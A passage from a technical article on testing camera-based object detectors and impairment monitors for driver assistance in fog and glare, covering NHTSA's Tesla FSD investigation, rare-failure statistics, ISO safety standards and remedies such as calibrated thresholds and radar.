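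An engineering analysis can end without a finding or lead to a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California on 13 October 2026, described the visibility investigation as still under way. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed this.

Nine crashes and 3.2 million vehicles are not enough information to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office published a letter arguing that Tesla may miss some of the most serious crashes because a car with a destroyed data link sends no report. The distance driven in poor visibility is also unknown. NHTSA asked for monthly mileage by model and driving mode, but not by weather.

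### Missing the car ahead or missing the fog

The detector and the impairment monitor, a program that judges whether the camera images are still usable, can fail separately:

| | Monitor gives a warning | Monitor gives no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Detector finds the car ahead | possibly a needless warning | normal driving |
| Detector misses the car ahead | the driver can brake if there is time | the driver may not know that braking is necessary |

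A better detector may be enough in light fog, but in a dense dust cloud the car ahead may have too little contrast for any camera-based detector to find, and then only the monitor can help.

Augmentation can be used to train and test both the detector and the monitor on single images. It is especially useful for the monitor because the engineer knows exactly how severe the simulated fog is. The engineer could run the detector on copies of each photograph with increasingly dense fog and label a copy "impaired" once the detector loses, say, a tenth of the objects within stopping distance. The monitor would then learn when this detector becomes unreliable, rather than when a scene looks foggy to a person.

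A monitor trained this way might learn to recognise errors in the simulation, so its final test needs real images. Recognising weather from a camera is difficult in any case. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, camera-only estimators failed to isolate fog.

Still images cannot show whether a warning comes early enough. NHTSA asked Tesla how long after an obstruction comes into view the system recognizes it, warns the driver and switches off. Researchers could use a video with gradually thickening fog to measure the delay before the warning. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 m during each second of delay. Studying how drivers respond requires tests with people. NHTSA also wants to know why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime.

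### Errors that an average hides

A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 21 m to stop if the system reacts within half a second and brakes at 7 m/s². Suppose two detectors face the same 1,000 pedestrians, 20 of them within that distance:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed within 21 m, out of 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Missed farther away, out of 980 | 300 | 280 |
| Missed overall | 30.0% | 28.5% |

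Detector B has the better overall rate, yet it misses a quarter of the people whom the car might hit.

AP and mAP also average over confidence thresholds, whereas a car uses a particular threshold while driving. Two detectors with the same mAP may miss quite different numbers of pedestrians at that threshold. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* criticises most research on bad weather for reporting AP or mAP without the miss rate at the threshold the car would use.

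Scores for single images also do not measure how long a miss lasts. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 20% of all frames. If each frame were independent, the chance of missing a pedestrian in ten successive frames would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But flare or a drop on the windscreen often persists from one frame to the next. If the probability that one miss follows another is 95%, the chance is 0.2 × 0.95⁹, or about 13%, although the miss rate per frame is still 20%. At ten frames per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 m during those ten frames.

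Augmented video therefore has to keep persistent effects in place from frame to frame. If the program redraws the drops on the windscreen at random for every frame, a pedestrian hidden in one frame will probably reappear in the next, and the test will underestimate long misses. A tracker carries detections over from earlier frames, so it can fill in a brief miss, but it cannot start following a person the detector has never found.

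### How many images a rare failure needs

If a failure has the probability *p* in each independent encounter, the chance of observing none in *n* encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, this chance must be at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A test on 1,000 images without a failure thus supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 0.3%. If a fleet meets 10,000 pedestrians a day in fog, that rate would allow up to 30 failures a day. Showing a rate below one in a million requires three million independent encounters without a failure. A single failure among the 1,000 images raises the upper limit to about 0.47%, and five raise it to about 1.05%.

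Current detectors miss too many objects for every miss to count as a failure. Neurocat's best version still missed 43% of labelled objects in rain. It would be more useful to count a failure only when the detector goes half a second without detecting a pedestrian within stopping distance, but testing this requires labelled video.

Augmentation can produce thousands of images cheaply, but 35 versions of one street do not contain 35 independent encounters. If a parked van half hides a pedestrian, it does so in every copy. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much the copies are worth:

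$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the total number of images, *m* is the number of versions of each photograph, and ρ is the correlation between failures on versions of the same photograph. A-BDD has 63,700 images made from 1,820 photographs. If a model passed on all of them, the result would depend strongly on ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of images | Upper limit on the failure rate |
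|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63,700 | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | about 14,500 | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | about 3,500 | 0.08% |
| 1 | 1,820 | 0.16% |

The formula describes the uncertainty of an average and is only approximate for a test with no failures. Such a test also can't be used to estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to count each photograph once. Photographs from the same drive may also be related, which would lower the count further.

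All of these limits apply only to the simulated weather, in the mixture of severities that the engineer chose. Applying them to the road assumes that the model fails equally often in the real condition, for which the evidence is still thin. The engineer also needs to know how common each condition *c* is:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{failure}\mid c)$$

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 happens in dense fog, and the system fails in 5% of those encounters and 0.01% of all others. Fog then adds 0.005 percentage points to the overall failure rate and the other conditions add about 0.01, so fog accounts for about a third of all failures. Random driving would take about a million encounters to yield 1,000 in fog, whereas augmentation can add fog to any suitable photograph. Augmentation is therefore useful for studying how often the system fails in fog, the second factor in the formula,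 but not how often fog occurs, the first factor.

In this example, a rise from 0.01% to 0.0125% in the other conditions would cancel the benefit of halving the failure rate in fog.

### What the safety standards ask of artificial data

ISO 21448 distinguishes known from unknown scenarios and hazardous from harmless ones. Developers have to argue that the remaining risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. Augmentation mainly provides evidence on known conditions, because someone has to think of a condition before simulating it. Random combinations of rain, flare and wet roads may reveal an unexpected interaction, but they won't expose a weakness in dust if the test program doesn't include dust. Finding unknown conditions still requires driving on real roads and studying what goes wrong.

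Under the standard, developers should also decide what risk they will accept and derive the extent of testing from it. The 3/p rule applies here and shows why images alone will rarely be enough to demonstrate a very low failure rate.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from 2024 on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, extends this approach to machine-learned components and their data. It asks developers to set safety requirements for their datasets and to check that the data meet them. For augmented images, four properties are especially important:

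| Property of the data | What an engineer could check |
|---|---|
| Representativeness | whether scenes and severities cover the ODD |
| Accuracy | whether the inherited labels still fit the changed image |
| Independence | whether a photograph and all its copies are in the same split, either training or test |
| Traceability | whether the source photograph, parameters, maps and software version are on record |

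Physical parameters make artificial images easier to trace, because the same settings and random seed reproduce the same image. Neither document sets a threshold for a realism score, such as FID, at which these images become acceptable, so developers have to justify using them for the specific claim they want to support. For example, simulated fog may be good evidence that a detector performs worse below a certain visibility but poor evidence of its exact failure rate.

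### Remedies that leave the detector's training alone

Because training on simulated weather has so far brought only modest gains on real images, engineers may do better to change how the vehicle uses the detector's output:

| Remedy | Possible benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for each weather condition | recovers objects that the detector found with low confidence | many more false boxes |
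| Flare-aware confidence | corrects misleading confidence near bright lamps | cannot restore an object without a box |
| Impairment monitor | warns the driver or slows the car | late or needless warnings |
| Radar or lidar | finds some objects that the camera misses | extra cost, and limits of its own |
| Narrower ODD | avoids dangerous conditions | the car has to recognise the limit |

**Weather-specific thresholds.** *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a project from November 2026, leaves the detector YOLOv8x unchanged and chooses a separate threshold for each condition from labelled real images. For *n* calibration images, it takes the highest threshold τ that satisfies

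$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\hat{R}(\tau)$ is the average share of objects missed in those images and α is the permitted share. With α = 20% and 128 images, the average in the calibration images may be at most 19.4%. With only 20 images, it may be at most 16%, which allows for the greater uncertainty.

On DAWN, a collection of about 1,000 real traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand, separate thresholds for each condition kept the share of missed objects at about 19% throughout and produced 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image. With a single threshold for all conditions, the share in fog was 25%. On night images from BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects. Keeping that share within 20% meant accepting 43 to 117 false boxes per image, so many that a car braking for each one could hardly drive.

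Between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching box even at the lowest confidence the detector was set to output, so no threshold could recover them. The guarantee holds only on average, and only if calibration and driving images come from the same distribution. Replacing real fog with simulated fog in the calibration images would therefore void the guarantee. The permitted miss rate of 20% is also far above the rates required for a safety argument.

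The project also proposes to let engineers state how many false alarms, λ, they would accept to avoid one miss. If a box has probability *p* of showing a real object, keeping it causes 1 − *p* false alarms on average. Dropping it causes *p* misses on average, which count as much as λ*p* false alarms. Keeping the box is therefore the better choice if *p* ≥ 1/(1 + λ), or 9.1% for λ = 10. In DAWN's fog images, 17% of the boxes near this cut-off were real, so the estimated probabilities were too low there.

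With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, this combined cost was between 2% lower and 3% higher than with a single threshold. Weather-specific thresholds can keep misses within a set limit, but they do not seem to give a better overall balance. The project's final experiments were still being planned.

**Flare-aware confidence.** The same approach could account for flare. The project estimates *p* from the detector's output, including each box's size, position and overlap with other boxes, but doesn't use the brightness of nearby lamps. An engineer could add the number of saturated pixels around the box as an input and learn its effect on *p* from photographs with simulated flare. This would help where emergency lights lower the confidence in a correctly placed box. It might also show that boxes on lens ghosts are often false. The corrections would need a separate test on real flare.

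An impairment monitor has to be accurate because dense fog and severe glare are rare. Suppose one minute in 1,000 is impaired, and the monitor recognises 95% of these minutes but raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In a million minutes, it gives 950 correct warnings and 9,990 false ones. Only about 9% of the warnings are correct, and drivers may learn to ignore them. Raising the threshold reduces the false warnings but makes the monitor miss more real impairments. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a monitor, and NHTSA's request for separate counts of each kind of error is more useful.

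Adding another sensor to the camera helps most if fog does not impair both. Car radar uses waves about 4 mm long, hundreds of times larger than a typical fog droplet, so fog scatters them very little. However, radar gives a coarser picture and can make it hard to tell a stationary car from a bridge or sign. Tesla gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us", and the agency has asked for the tests and internal discussions behind it.

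Lidar provides its own light and works well at night, but its pulses must cross the fog twice. With an extinction coefficient of 0.02 per metre, a car 100 m away keeps 14% of its contrast in a camera image, while only 2% of the lidar light survives the round trip. The two percentages measure different things, but both sensors get worse in the same fog. To test a system that combines them, an augmentation must therefore alter the lidar data consistently with the image, as Mohamed and Huang's program does.

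The manufacturer can also narrow the operational design domain (ODD) by excluding fog when visibility is below a certain distance or by lowering the permitted speed. If a detector reliably finds stationary cars up to 50 m away in fog, a system that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop in time from speeds of up to about 83 km/h. If the system relies on a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to notice the danger and brake, the limit falls to about 51 km/h. Both speeds would be lower on a wet road.

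Engineers can estimate the detection distance by testing on images augmented with increasingly severe fog, then check the estimate in real fog with measured visibility. The car then needs a monitor that recognises when visibility falls below the limit. Tesla's public statements describe no such restriction. In its letter, NHTSA lists a post in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and asks the company whether this matches what the system can do.
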